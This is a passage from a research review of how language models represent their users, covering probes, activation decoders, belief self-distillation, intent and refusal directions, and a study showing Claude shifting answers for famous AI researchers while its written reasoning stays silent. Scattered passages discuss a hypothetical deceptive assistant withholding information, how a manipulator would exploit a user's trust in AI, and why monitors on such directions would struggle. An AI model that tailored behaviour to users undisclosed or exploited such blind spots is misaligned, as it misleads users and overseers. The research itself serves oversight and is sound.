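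A more convincing test would be to find a conversation that has shifted the reading on its own, reverse the shift, and see whether the reply changes back. *What gives you away* has one example, from which it does not generalise. A user asks how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight, and the probe gives an 88% probability that the user is male. With one emoji added, the probe gives a 90% probability that the user is female, and the reply dwells more on anxiety and reassurance. Steering the activations back towards "male", with the emoji still there, removes the extra reassurance.

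Neplenbroek and colleagues tried something similar on a larger scale, with a less encouraging result. Their probes had an extra category for "no information", and when stereotyped topics had led a model to assume something about the user, they steered the model towards that category. Its answers generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. When the user had stated an identity that clashed with the stereotypes, steering towards that identity worked well. Adding a trait was therefore easier than removing one, which counts somewhat against the idea that the probe's direction carries the model's natural inference. However, the model may also store the inference elsewhere, or "no information" may not correspond to any direction.

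### Probes tested on cues they never saw

The truth probes passed Garg's test because the subject changed between training and testing. Two of the user-model experiments make a similar change, although neither reports a text baseline.

Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes only on introductions, such as a user saying hello and giving their age as 16. They then applied the probes to conversations that never state the trait but mention stereotyped foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. With stereotypically Asian items such as miso soup, the probe on Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% for neutral items. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 24.6% and zero. A word counter trained on those introductions could not have learned to link miso soup with any group, so the link must come from the language model. When asked directly, the models almost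 never named the stereotyped group, so asking them what they had assumed would not have revealed the association.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on four newer models of up to 24 billion parameters. To train the probes to separate the user from other people, they used prompts that state the user's traits and mention someone with different ones, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". They then tested the probes on prompts that give only a name or a job. For Magistral, the largest model, the gender probe ranked a typically female first name above a typically male one about 99% of the time. Across 50 occupations, the probes' gender readings correlated with the actual share of women in each, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models. A text baseline trained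 on the same disclosures should be close to chance on names it has never seen.

These results largely answer Garg, because the models connect indirect cues with the same directions that explicit statements activate, which word counts can't explain. It is less clear that the directions describe the user. The name prompts don't test this, since "Connor" is a male name whoever mentions it and no other person appears in the prompts. On the small Llama model in *What gives you away*, a message with "My husband and I" reads as slightly more male than one with "My wife and I", although "I have a husband" reads as female. In the comments, the post's author reports that mentioning a brother or sister also shifts the user's apparent gender. A probe like this partly detects which gendered words have appeared.

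Absolute readings also need caution. On the same model, the probability of "male" is 0.94 for a neutral question, and adding "as a mum of three" only lowers it to 0.50. That is a large drop, but the reading starts so close to "male" that the phrase doesn't tip it to "female". In Neplenbroek's experiments, the age probes on Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" in conversations that contained no clue about age. A dashboard would show a confident estimate for both the neutral question and these conversations.

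### What would decide the matter

Garg says that testing for a user model would need data in which the wording does not cue the trait. The conversations must still contain some evidence of the trait, or the model couldn't infer it either. A model with general knowledge must be able to use that evidence, but a simple classifier must not be able to learn to use it from the labelled examples. The simple classifier should therefore score low on this data (Garg's "floor"), while a model with general knowledge should be able to score high (the "ceiling").

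Short conversations with real users may reveal too little about their traits for any method to do much better than guessing. Role-played conversations tend to have the opposite problem, because they make the traits so obvious that simple methods do almost as well as the best ones. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), the large model Kimi K2.6 guessed users' traits from existing collections of real conversations, and for most traits it did no better than always naming the most common group. Probes on smaller models beat that baseline in some of the later layers but still scored poorly. Longer records contain more information. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B could predict gender from people's ChatGPT histories with an F1 score of 0.76 (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1), even with identifying details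 removed.

Garg computed no baseline for the Reddit comments, where the probes scored 0.85 and 0.895. A useful test would be to train the word counter on the existing role-played conversations and run it on the same comments. The reading probes would be clearly ahead if the word counter scored close to 0.76, as it did when moving from GPT-3.5's conversations to Llama-2-Chat's, but the Reddit result would add little if it scored 0.85.

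A purpose-built dataset could do better. Suppose a user asks for help with a pension form and mentions that they left school the year the Berlin Wall fell. A model trained on that date can infer that the user is now in their fifties. If every conversation uses a different event, a classifier that only counts words can't learn which events go with which ages, so it should score near chance. Pension forms would have to appear equally often for all ages, or they would become a cue. In a matching conversation, the user's neighbour left school that year, and the age read for the user should not change. Human readers could check the data for unintended cues. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), annotators could infer the writer's gender from 18.3% of 120 posts that contained no demographic labels.

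If a control probe beat the floor on such data, that would show that the model had inferred the user's age without being asked. Researchers could then test whether the inference affects the advice by swapping activations along the probe's direction between two conversations, in amounts that actually occur.

The labels would still be a problem. Chen and colleagues trained their probes to predict the user's actual attributes, but a user model consists of the attributes the language model assigns to the user. If a model represents a 50-year-old as a teenager, a probe that outputs "teenager" has read the user model correctly, but this kind of training counts its answer as an error. Belief self-distillation and decoders trained on revealed beliefs both avoid this by taking their labels from the model's own assumptions.

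## Training a decoder to answer questions about the user model

A chat model's replies depend on its assumptions about the user, which may be wrong. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Transluce tried to read these assumptions. They trained a decoder, a second language model that receives the first model's activations and a question in plain English, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?", and writes an answer.

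### Measuring what a model assumes

A chat model may decline to guess a user's gender but still give answers that assume one. Choi and colleagues therefore use revealed beliefs, which they infer from the model's answers to follow-up questions. Suppose a user mentions crossing Shibuya on the way to work, then asks where to renew a driving licence. A specific answer depends on the country. If the model names the Kanda renewal centre in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user is in Japan.

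A judging model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads each answer and picks the value that the assistant assumed from a list that includes "none of the above". The researchers record the probability it gives to each option. They repeat the question with the options in different orders, in case the judge favours a position on the list, and average over the orders and over several sampled answers:

p(a) = average over answers of [(1/m) · Σ p_judge(a | order j, answer)]

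Here a is a possible value, such as Japan, and m is the number of orders. With invented figures for two answers to the licence question, the calculation looks like this:

| Sampled answer | Japan | United States | None of the above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the Kanda renewal centre | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Suggests the local licensing office | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

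The revealed belief is Japan, though not a firm one.

To build training examples, the researchers told the model something about the user. They kept an example only if the value they had supplied became the most probable one and its probability exceeded the baseline by more than 0.01. The baseline is the probability implied by the model's answers when it knows nothing about the user. The second condition matters because these models tend to assume that a user is American. If the probability of "United States" is 0.50 both before and after the model learns that the user is American, its answers are right but don't show that it used the information.

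### The decoder and its training data

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced this way of training a decoder in *LatentQA* (2024). They tested whether a decoder could work out a hidden system prompt, the instructions a chat model receives before the conversation starts. Their decoder received only the activations from the user's message. It did 10.8 percentage points better than GPT-4, which received the message itself and the model's reply.

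Choi and colleagues start with a copy of the chat model they want to read. They feed it a row of question marks followed by a question about the user, and overwrite the activations at the question marks with activations from the chat model. They then fine-tune the copy to raise

log p(answer | question, activations)

averaged over the training examples. Since the decoder is already a language model, they expected it to cope with questions about attributes it had never trained on, which an ordinary probe can't do.

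The training data, called SynthSys, cover 80 attributes with 3 to 20 values each. In one example, the system prompt describes a user who exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. The researchers wrote about 400,000 such pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and 420,000 for Llama-3.1-70B. About a fifth of the 8B pairs (78,964) and a quarter of the 70B pairs (109,514) passed the two checks. Two stronger models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, checked these again and wrote questions and answers to train the decoder.

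The decoder receives activations from the user's message only. A user's question about calories doesn't mention exercise, so the decoder can answer correctly about exercise only if the chat model's attention has carried that information from the system prompt. The researchers also kept six attributes, including gender, age group and marital status, out of the main training set to test whether the decoder could read them anyway.

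### Three tests

Write h for the chat model's activations on a conversation x, Â(h) for the value the decoder reports, and R(x) for the revealed belief. Choi and colleagues define three tests:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | How often Â(h) = R(x) |
| Control | After steering h to h′ so that the decoder reports a chosen value a′, how often R(x; h′) = a′ |
| Decoder-control alignment | After h changes to h′, how often Â(h′) = R(x; h′) |

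Control tests whether the chat model uses what the decoder reads, which consistency alone would not show. Alignment tests whether the decoder's answers still match the model's assumptions after something alters them.

### What the decoder read from real conversations

The hardest reading test used PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations with survey answers about each user. On Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder correctly identified the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the model was asked directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time.

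The first result is modest, since guessing would score about 50% if men and women were equally common. But the 73% is the better measure of how well the decoder reads the user model, because a decoder that reads it correctly should repeat the model's mistakes. If both scores come from the same conversations, the model's revealed belief must have been wrong in at least 12% of them to produce the gap between the scores.

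The decoder also predicted revealed beliefs better than a linear probe trained on PRISM users' actual genders. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence for training on revealed beliefs, but the decoder and probe differ in other ways too. The probe used only the last five word fragments before the reply, while the decoder used the whole of the user's last message. A cleaner comparison is between decoders trained with and without the filter for revealed beliefs. Those trained on filtered data generally did as well or better, but the filter also removes poor examples, which could explain the gain. A decoder trained on the general-purpose data from *LatentQA* did about as well on PRISM as one trained on SynthSys, so data made specially for user models may add little for reading real chats.

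On Llama-3.1-70B, the decoder identified the user's gender correctly only 47% of the time. Asking the model directly was far less accurate, at 26% for an open question and 6% for multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable. However, two models are weak evidence for a trend, and the larger one may be more reluctant to guess a person's gender.

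### Changing the user model

The researchers built one decoder that reads a single middle layer and another that reads every layer. The two read about equally well, but only the second could reliably steer the chat model.

To make Llama treat a Swiss user as Lebanese, for example, they wrote ten questions whose answers imply Lebanon. They then adjusted the activations in 20 small steps, each of which made the decoder more likely to give those answers, and put the result back into the chat model. With the all-layer decoder, the chat model's answers gradually shifted to the new value for most pairs they tried. With the single-layer decoder, the decoder's answer changed in much the same way, but the chat model's behaviour often didn't change with it.

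One likely reason is that the procedure looks for any change that makes the decoder give the desired answer, and some of these changes have no effect on what the chat model does. The chat model may also hold the same information in other layers, which a change to one layer leaves intact. Either way, a decoder can be accurate and still be a poor guide to which activations to change.

Even the all-layer decoder had lower alignment scores for country, occupation and religion than for gender. These scores are hard to interpret because they come from multiplying the decoder's probabilities by the chat model's and averaging over the 20 steps. If both models assign Lebanon a 50% probability at every step, they agree perfectly but score well below 1.

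A second experiment changed the chat model without using the decoder. Choi and colleagues used a separate method for tracing how a network arrives at an answer to find neurons, single units inside the MLPs, that strongly influence which country the model assigns to the user. They found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. In one test, a user says they can't start the day without kimchi stew and asks for a Wikipedia-style biography box about themselves. As the researchers turned up the France neurons, the chat model became more likely to fill in "France" as the country. The decoder's answer tracked this change fairly closely, although it had never been trained on such edits. The single-layer decoder tracked it as well as the all-layer one.

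### Is the decoder reading or guessing?

Barez and colleagues warn that this kind of decoder may reconstruct the original text from the activations and work out an answer from that. This is a particular problem for user models because the decoder started as a copy of the chat model, so it would tend to make the same assumptions from the same text. Its answer could then match the revealed belief even if the chat model had not yet assumed anything.

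A useful baseline would be to train the same decoder on the same revealed beliefs but give it the text of the conversation instead of the activations. If it also reached 73% on PRISM, the activations would have added nothing. Choi and colleagues compare their decoder with probes and with direct questions, but neither comparison rules out this possibility.

The neuron edits are the best evidence that the decoder does more than guess, because they change its answer while the user's words stay the same. But the France neurons may represent France in general, not the user's nationality, and editing them would then still change both the decoder's answer and the biography box in the same way. Repeating the experiment with a user who describes a French neighbour could test whether the decoder reports that the *user* is French.

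Another way to rule out guessing is to ask about facts that the text doesn't contain. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a much wider range of questions, then applied them to models that had learned the biographies of fictional people. The prompt gave only a person's name, so a decoder could not find, say, their favourite food by reconstructing the prompt. Decoders for three open models answered about 14% of these questions correctly, compared with 5% for untrained copies, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These decoders can read some information absent from the text, but they miss most of it. Their answers also rarely indicate uncertainty, and they often give a wrong answer where they should give none.

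The labels have a similar problem, because a request for a biography box forces the model to choose a gender when it might not have done so otherwise. The choice also depends on the request. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They found only two requests that worked, the biography box and an obituary, and kept the conversations in which both gave the same gender. They found none that worked for other attributes or for the 70B model. The evidence about revealed beliefs in real conversations is therefore limited to gender in one fairly small model.

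The training examples are also easier than real conversations, because the system prompt states the user's attribute and the chat model only has to retain and use it. With a real user, the model would have to infer the attribute from hints. Choi and colleagues define attributes broadly enough to include whether a user knows a particular fact, but they mostly report results for demographic traits, which would be less useful to a deceptive assistant than what the user knows.

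Revealed beliefs might be misleading when the model is deceptive. Suppose an assistant is trying to keep a traveller in the station café, so it doesn't mention that the train has moved to another gate. A judge could take its silence to mean that it assumes the traveller already knows. The method infers the model's assumptions from its answers on the premise that the model is trying to be helpful, so a decoder trained on a deceptive model's answers would learn some wrong labels.

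### Later decoders

Transluce followed this work with a decoder whose evidence people can inspect. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) limit the information that passes from the chat model to the decoder. For each word fragment, an encoder selects 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, and the decoder receives only those. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

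They trained this decoder on 78 of the SynthSys attributes and tested it on the other two, gender and age. With enough training on ordinary web text, it did about as well as a decoder that saw all the activations. But the concepts can be hard to interpret. In one example where the system prompt implied a male user, the relevant concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis". These names might be part of how the model represents a man, or the decoder might have learned to treat male names as a clue that the user is male.

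Karvonen and colleagues tested their decoders on versions of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume that every user was a man, or that every user was a woman, and to deny it when asked. The prompts don't give the gender away, so a word counter could not solve this task. The test is limited because the model makes the same assumption about everyone, so it doesn't have to infer anything from what a particular user says. The results also depended heavily on how the decoder was trained. One trained only on questions about system prompts scored 91% with the best learning rate (the size of each training step) and 65% with the next best.

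In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) question whether such decoders need training. Their system, HARP, gives a language model a searchable store of 26 million activations, each with the text it came from, and simple tools for comparing activations. On the same gender task, HARP scored 94%, a trained decoder 91%, and a method based on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a dictionary of features, 72%. The trained decoder did better at finding secret words, scoring 80% to HARP's 73%. For the gender task, HARP built a probe for gender and applied it to the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original, which an auditor of an ordinary chat model may not have.

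All of these systems need someone to choose a trait to ask about. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without needing a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation h into a short description, and the second produces a reconstruction ĥ from the description alone. Training reduces the squared distance between them, ‖h − ĥ‖².

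The descriptions sometimes mention a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it, and they became more informative during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on the same tests. They also found that descriptions often include false details, though general themes are more reliable. A description covers only one layer, so it may leave things out. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that reading 28 layers at once made it easier to find secret words that were clearest in the early layers.

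During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, early versions sometimes replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, and they mentioned Russian even before the message reached the word "vodka", the most obvious cue. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They suspected a fault in the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while the replies were left in their original languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would have thought to ask a decoder the right question. They add that if they had asked whether the model thought the user was Russian, the decoder could have guessed the answer from the question.

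The faulty data explain the Russian replies, but they don't show that the model had a belief about the user. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description may still be wrong about what the activation does. Here, "the user is Russian" and "the reply should be in Russian" might reconstruct the activation equally well, and the faulty data could have taught the model either.

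A revealed-belief test could help to distinguish a belief that the user speaks Russian from preparation to write in Russian. Researchers could continue the conversation by asking for help with English pronunciation and requesting a reply in English. If the model focused on sounds that Russian speakers find difficult, and didn't do so when asked the same thing in a new conversation, it had probably taken the user for a Russian speaker. If it gave general advice, it may only have been preparing to write in Russian.

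## Reading and changing what a model takes its user to intend

A decoder can correctly answer questions about a chat model's user without reading anything the chat model relies on. Belief self-distillation guards against this by making the chat model itself use whatever the researchers read out. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to several kinds of belief, including whether the user is benign or adversarial. Intent here means what a user is trying to achieve, whereas for Cicero it meant a set of orders.

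### Passing a belief through 128 numbers

The method covers 13 attributes. Five are demographic, such as gender and income. The others include how far the user trusts AI, how well they tolerate its mistakes, and their intent. Nobody has to know who the users really are, because the labels come from the model, as they do with revealed beliefs. Training works as follows:

1. After a conversation, the researchers ask the model multiple-choice questions about its user, such as "Which best describes this user's intent?" They vary the wording, rotate the options so that each one appears under every letter, and average the probabilities that the model gives to each option. The result, b, is the belief they want to recover.
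2. One copy of the model, the teacher, processes the conversation with no question added. The researchers take its activations h at the last position of one layer and multiply them by a matrix A, the read map. This turns 4,096 numbers into a user vector of 128: v = A·h.
3. A second copy, the student, receives a multiple-choice question but never sees the conversation. At the same layer, a matrix B, the write map, adds the user vector to the student's activations: h_new = h_student + B·v.
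4. The student answers, which gives a second set of probabilities, b̂. Training adjusts A and B, and leaves the model alone, to reduce the average KL divergence between b and b̂, the measure that piKL uses for the gap between a policy and its anchor.

Suppose that after some conversation the model gives a 90% probability that the user is benign, while the student, given no information about the user, gives 60%. The divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. If the user vector raises the student's probability to 85%, the divergence falls to about 0.01.

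Unlike an ordinary probe, which can use any pattern in the activations, even one the model doesn't use, this method requires a vector that the model can use. The student can match b only if v contains the belief, which makes the vector readable, and B puts the belief where the student's later layers will use it, which makes the vector causal. The single-layer decoder that Choi and colleagues built lacked this causal property, because they could change the decoder's answers without reliably changing the chat model's behaviour.

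The design also partly addresses the worry that a question may cause a model to work out a belief it didn't have before. The questions supply the labels, but the teacher never sees a question, so everything in v was already present in the activations. Some of it might still be evidence rather than a conclusion. If a user has been asking about ski resorts, v might contain only "ski resorts" and leave the student to infer "high income" when asked. However, linear probes can read many of the beliefs directly from v, which suggests that it already contains at least some of the conclusions.

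The small size of v doesn't force it to be a general picture of the user either. It could hold little more than the answers to these particular questions. The 13 attributes have 44 possible values in total, and the probabilities for each attribute add up to 1, so 31 of the vector's 128 numbers would be enough to record every answer.

### What the vector can read and change

Holmov and colleagues trained the maps on about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts, which they added because hostile users are rare in ordinary chats. To steer a belief about income, for example, they used B to add the difference between the average user vectors for low and high incomes. They then counted how many of the model's multiple-choice answers changed. The reading scores in the table are F1 scores averaged over the possible values, so that rare values count as much as common ones.

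| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading from the user vector | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Reading from the raw activations | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Reading from random vectors | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Answers flipped, user vector | 78% | 51% | 44% |
| Answers flipped, raw activations | 21% | 38% | 21% |
| Answers flipped, random direction | 13% | 27% | 15% |

The vector has no advantage over the raw activations for reading beliefs, but it does for steering. Much of that advantage depends on the write map, B. Holmov and colleagues compared the trained B with a random matrix of the same shape, and the trained one did better for 85 of the 86 pairs of values on Llama, 71 on OLMo and 62 on Qwen.

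The comparison with raw activations favors the method, though, because B was trained to change answers to exactly this kind of multiple-choice question, while steering with raw activations involved no such training. For ordinary replies, Holmov and colleagues show examples, such as a story whose main character changes, but they don't report how often this works. They also chose the steering strength that flipped the most answers without breaking too many of them. On Llama, they tried additions almost twice the average size of the activations themselves, which may be a larger change than a real conversation ever produces.

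Steering was also imprecise. On Llama, it flipped 37% of the answers about attributes it was not aimed at, which is more than steering with raw activations flipped on its target. Some of this is reasonable, since a model that comes to see its user as hostile should probably also reconsider whether they are benign. But it complicates any experiment that changes one belief to see whether the reply depends on it, because a change in another belief may have altered the reply.

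The same problem can also arise when researchers remove an inferred attribute instead of adding one. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user gave demographic hints, such as slang or a favourite food, and ended each by asking for film recommendations. The more the activations differed within a pair, the more the recommendations tended to differ, with correlations of up to 0.87. Deleting the direction of that difference made the recommendations less stereotyped, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics. But when a conversation hinted at two attributes, whether they could delete one without affecting the other depended heavily on the model and the attributes.

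### Stated traits and inferred ones

Many user-model probes learn from messages in which users state a trait outright. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on introductions of this kind and reached 100% accuracy in cross-validation. Holmov and colleagues built a similar probe to test whether it would also work on natural conversations. Their training texts put a statement such as "I don't have much money" before an unrelated request.

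| Probe trained on | Score on stated traits | Score on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated traits | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Beliefs inferred from natural conversations | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

On natural conversations, the probes trained on stated traits did little better than guessing, which would score about 0.34. Holmov and colleagues conclude that artificial cues can produce representations quite unlike those that arise naturally.

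The second row of the table is evidence against that explanation. If models represented stated and inferred traits in unrelated ways, probes trained on natural conversations should have failed on the statements too, but they did fairly well. A simpler explanation is that the first set of probes learned the wording of the statements. Each value had only four phrasings, and the test included held-out requests but no held-out phrasings, so a probe could score 0.98 by recognising four sentences for each value. The "natural" score also measures agreement with the model's own multiple-choice answers, which are harder to predict than a trait the user has just stated.

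Training probes on stated traits sometimes works. Neplenbroek and colleagues' probes responded to miso soup and other stereotyped items that weren't in their training data. But a near-perfect score on stated traits doesn't show how well a probe will do on real conversations, so anyone who wants to monitor real users should test their probes on those conversations.

Even a probe trained on natural conversations has to detect small differences, because the user vectors all point in much the same direction. Their average cosine similarity to their mean is about 0.9. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The probes decode the mean vector as a default user who is male, European, middle-income, apolitical and benign. A model's inferences about a particular person are modest departures from that default.

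### One direction for four judgements

Four of the steering directions were almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. They run from adversarial to benign intent, from scepticism of AI to trust in it, from low to high tolerance of its errors, and from a hostile to a conversational style. Holmov and colleagues suggest that models represent users along this single axis and adjust their caution to match.

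Holmov and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 390 questions from a collection of forbidden questions. A question's position along the intent direction predicted with 88% accuracy whether the model would refuse it, with an AUC of 0.94. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen refused question scores as more adversarial than a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing gives 0.5. They also report that changing the inferred intent had a larger effect on how often the model refused the same requests than changing the inferred gender did.

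The single axis may partly reflect the training data. More than half of the texts were adversarial prompts, and the rest were ordinary chats. If the users the model judged hostile, sceptical, intolerant of errors or adversarial came mostly from the adversarial prompts, all four directions would point from those prompts towards ordinary chats. They would line up even if the model represented the four judgements separately. Recomputing the directions from the ordinary chats alone would show whether they still line up.

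If it does, manipulation will be harder to detect. Of the 13 attributes, trust in AI and tolerance of its errors are among the most useful to a manipulator, who needs to know whether the target will believe the next claim. But a step along one attribute's direction is also, on average, nine tenths of a step along the others. A monitor that measured only the position on this shared axis could barely distinguish "this user will believe me" from "this user means no harm", and most honest conversations would trigger it.

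### Hostile intent or hostile wording?

The refusal results could mean that the model forms a view of the person and acts on it, but the direction might instead record that the wording is aggressive, or that the request is dangerous whoever makes it. Either would also predict refusal, and changing either could change refusal. Holmov and colleagues don't report a text baseline for the 0.94. If Llama refuses questions on some subjects and answers questions on others, a classifier that only counts words might come close to that figure.

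Other research gives good reason to want that baseline. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious requests from ordinary ones, using several datasets that included the same forbidden questions. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious requests but keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. On one dataset, the accuracy of a probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5% to 20.6%, because the probe classified most of the harmless versions as malicious. Rephrasing the harmless versions brought its accuracy back to 96.0%. The researchers conclude that such probes mainly learn the phrasing of malicious requests and certain trigger words.

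Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested whether such probes can distinguish harmful from legitimate requests on the same subject. For example, a request for help spreading a malicious program might be paired with a security team's request for help analysing it. Schwarz trained the probes on general collections of harmful and harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to 70 such pairs.

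| | AUC on general requests | AUC on same-subject pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on five models | 0.996–0.999 | 0.70–0.86 |
| Word and letter counts | 0.98–0.99 | 0.54–0.57 |

The probes could still partly distinguish the requests when the word counts were almost no help, so the activations contain information that is not in the word counts. The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of the pairs, but scores overlapped so much across pairs that no single threshold worked well. With thresholds set on the general requests, the probes would have blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

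Probes trained on the matched pairs did much better, with an AUC of at least 0.98 on unseen pairs. A classifier trained the same way on word counts reached 0.95, so even the matched pairs had learnable differences in wording. Schwarz also notes that the labels describe what a request asks for, not the sender's hidden intention or real authority.

Holmov and colleagues found their intent direction with a different method, and it might do better on Schwarz's pairs. The test would be worth running on several versions of the direction, because Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that two ways of summarising the same layer's activations gave "harmful intent" directions 73° apart.

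### An intent that the words don't give away

The birdhouse messages that Kwon wrote in July 2026 are much better evidence that a model can represent what someone wants. The probe on Qwen2.5-3B distinguished senders who wanted recognition from those who wanted criticism, while word counts did no better than chance. Kwon held back one of the eight pairs of phrasings for each test, so the words that indicated the intent in training were of little help.

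Kwon also ruled out several things that the probe might have been detecting instead of intent:

- **Whether the sender makes a request.** "Be blunt" is an instruction, and "I'm proud of this one" isn't. When both kinds of sender gave an instruction, the best probes on four models still scored 0.96 to 1.00, compared with 0.69 for word counts.
- **A stated preference.** Some messages only implied what the sender wanted. A birdhouse that is a present for the sender's mother calls for appreciation, and one that is going into a portfolio calls for scrutiny. Probes on six models scored 0.87 to 0.95, and word counts 0.65.
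- **A warm tone.** Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for each intent, then trained a probe on the warm ones and tested it on the neutral ones. It scored 0.83 on Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.63 on Llama-3.1-8B, so tone may explain part of the result on Llama.

The probes also worked on models before they had instruction training, which suggests that models learn to represent this kind of intent from ordinary text.

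Qwen2.5-3B represented the user's intent more reliably than it acted on it. A prompt that explained the intent reduced the share of unwanted feedback from 35% to 7%, but a vaguer prompt telling the model to consider what the user was looking for raised it to 55%.

Steering also removed nearly all of the unwanted feedback, but when Kwon applied it to messages that asked for criticism, the share that received any fell from about 80% to about 10% on two Qwen models. To check whether the direction simply controls how much feedback the model gives, Kwon fitted a second direction to the replies alone, ignoring what the senders wanted. The two directions were nearly at right angles, so the steering probably changed something closer to the inferred intent, which then overrode the request in the message.

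This doesn't hold for every intent. In another set of messages, the sender wanted either sympathy for a problem or help solving it. The models represented this difference, and probes scored 0.71 to 0.86 at detecting it, compared with 0.57 for word counts. But steering along the probe's direction had no more effect on the models' replies than steering in random directions.

### Recognising a harmful purpose and acting on it

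The same gap appears when the question is whether a user means harm. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks, along with a set of paraphrases of each ambiguous version, and gave them to 20 models. On average, a model answered some paraphrases safely and others unsafely in 25% of the sets, although every paraphrase in a set left the user's purpose equally ambiguous.

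Uppaal and colleagues then asked the model what kind of answer would be appropriate for the ambiguous requests it had answered unsafely. Sometimes it chose an answer without limits, so it had failed to notice the risk. In other cases it chose a limited answer or a refusal, so it could recognise the risk but had not acted on it. GPT-5.4's failures were more often of the second kind. But as with the guesses about dating profiles, a model that recognises a risk when asked may not have considered it while answering.

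Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, first checked that a model could infer the same underlying intent from two versions of a request. Adding specific context still lowered the refusal rate by 17.5 percentage points. Even a classifier that writes down the user's goal may not use it. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes one that often identified the goal correctly but then chose the wrong label because of alarming keywords.

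These results make the direction that predicts refusal harder to interpret. If models often refuse because of wording even when they can recover the intent, a direction that predicts refusal very well may reflect the wording.

Kwon's design could help settle this. Suppose four travellers end their messages to a station's assistant with the same question: "How do I open the gate without a ticket?" Two are station workers whose passes are broken, and two want to avoid paying. In each pair, one is polite and the other is rude. Researchers could write many versions of each message, so that no particular words identify the fare-dodgers, and then read the user vector just before the reply.

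| Traveller | Reading if the direction follows intent | Reading if it follows tone | Reading if it follows the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite employee | Benign | Benign | Same for all four |
| Rude employee | Benign | Adversarial | Same for all four |
| Polite fare-dodger | Adversarial | Benign | Same for all four |
| Rude fare-dodger | Adversarial | Adversarial | Same for all four |

The polite fare-dodger and the rude employee are the important cases. The model may well confuse hostile style with adversarial intent, since the directions for the two match so closely. If it doesn't, researchers could swap the user vectors of the polite fare-dodger and the polite employee and see whether the assistant now explains the gate to the fare-dodger and refuses to explain it to the employee. If so, that would be good evidence that the vector represents a judgement about the user, and that the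 judgement affects what the model tells them.

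## How leading chat models change their behaviour with the user and say nothing of it

Outside researchers usually can't read the activations of leading chat models, so most experiments with probes and decoders have used smaller, open models. But anyone can change who the user appears to be, keep the request the same, and compare the answers. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, Transluce, August 2026) used this method. Claude's answers shifted slightly for well-known AI researchers, and its written reasoning almost never mentioned who the user was.

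### Changing only the user's identity

Claude is often told who it is talking to. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes the email address of the user's account in the text the model receives. Zhong and colleagues supplied identities in the same way and added a memory file with the user's name and their employer or job. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 what it knew about the user, it recalled specific achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous users.

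The study used 280 identities in four groups of 70, chosen to separate the effect of a famous name from that of an employer. Each "invented colleague" shares an employer with one of the AI figures but has a name nobody would recognise.

| Group | Famous name | AI employer | Shift in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI figures | Yes | Usually | −1.4 points |
| Invented colleagues | No | Usually | Same direction, smaller |
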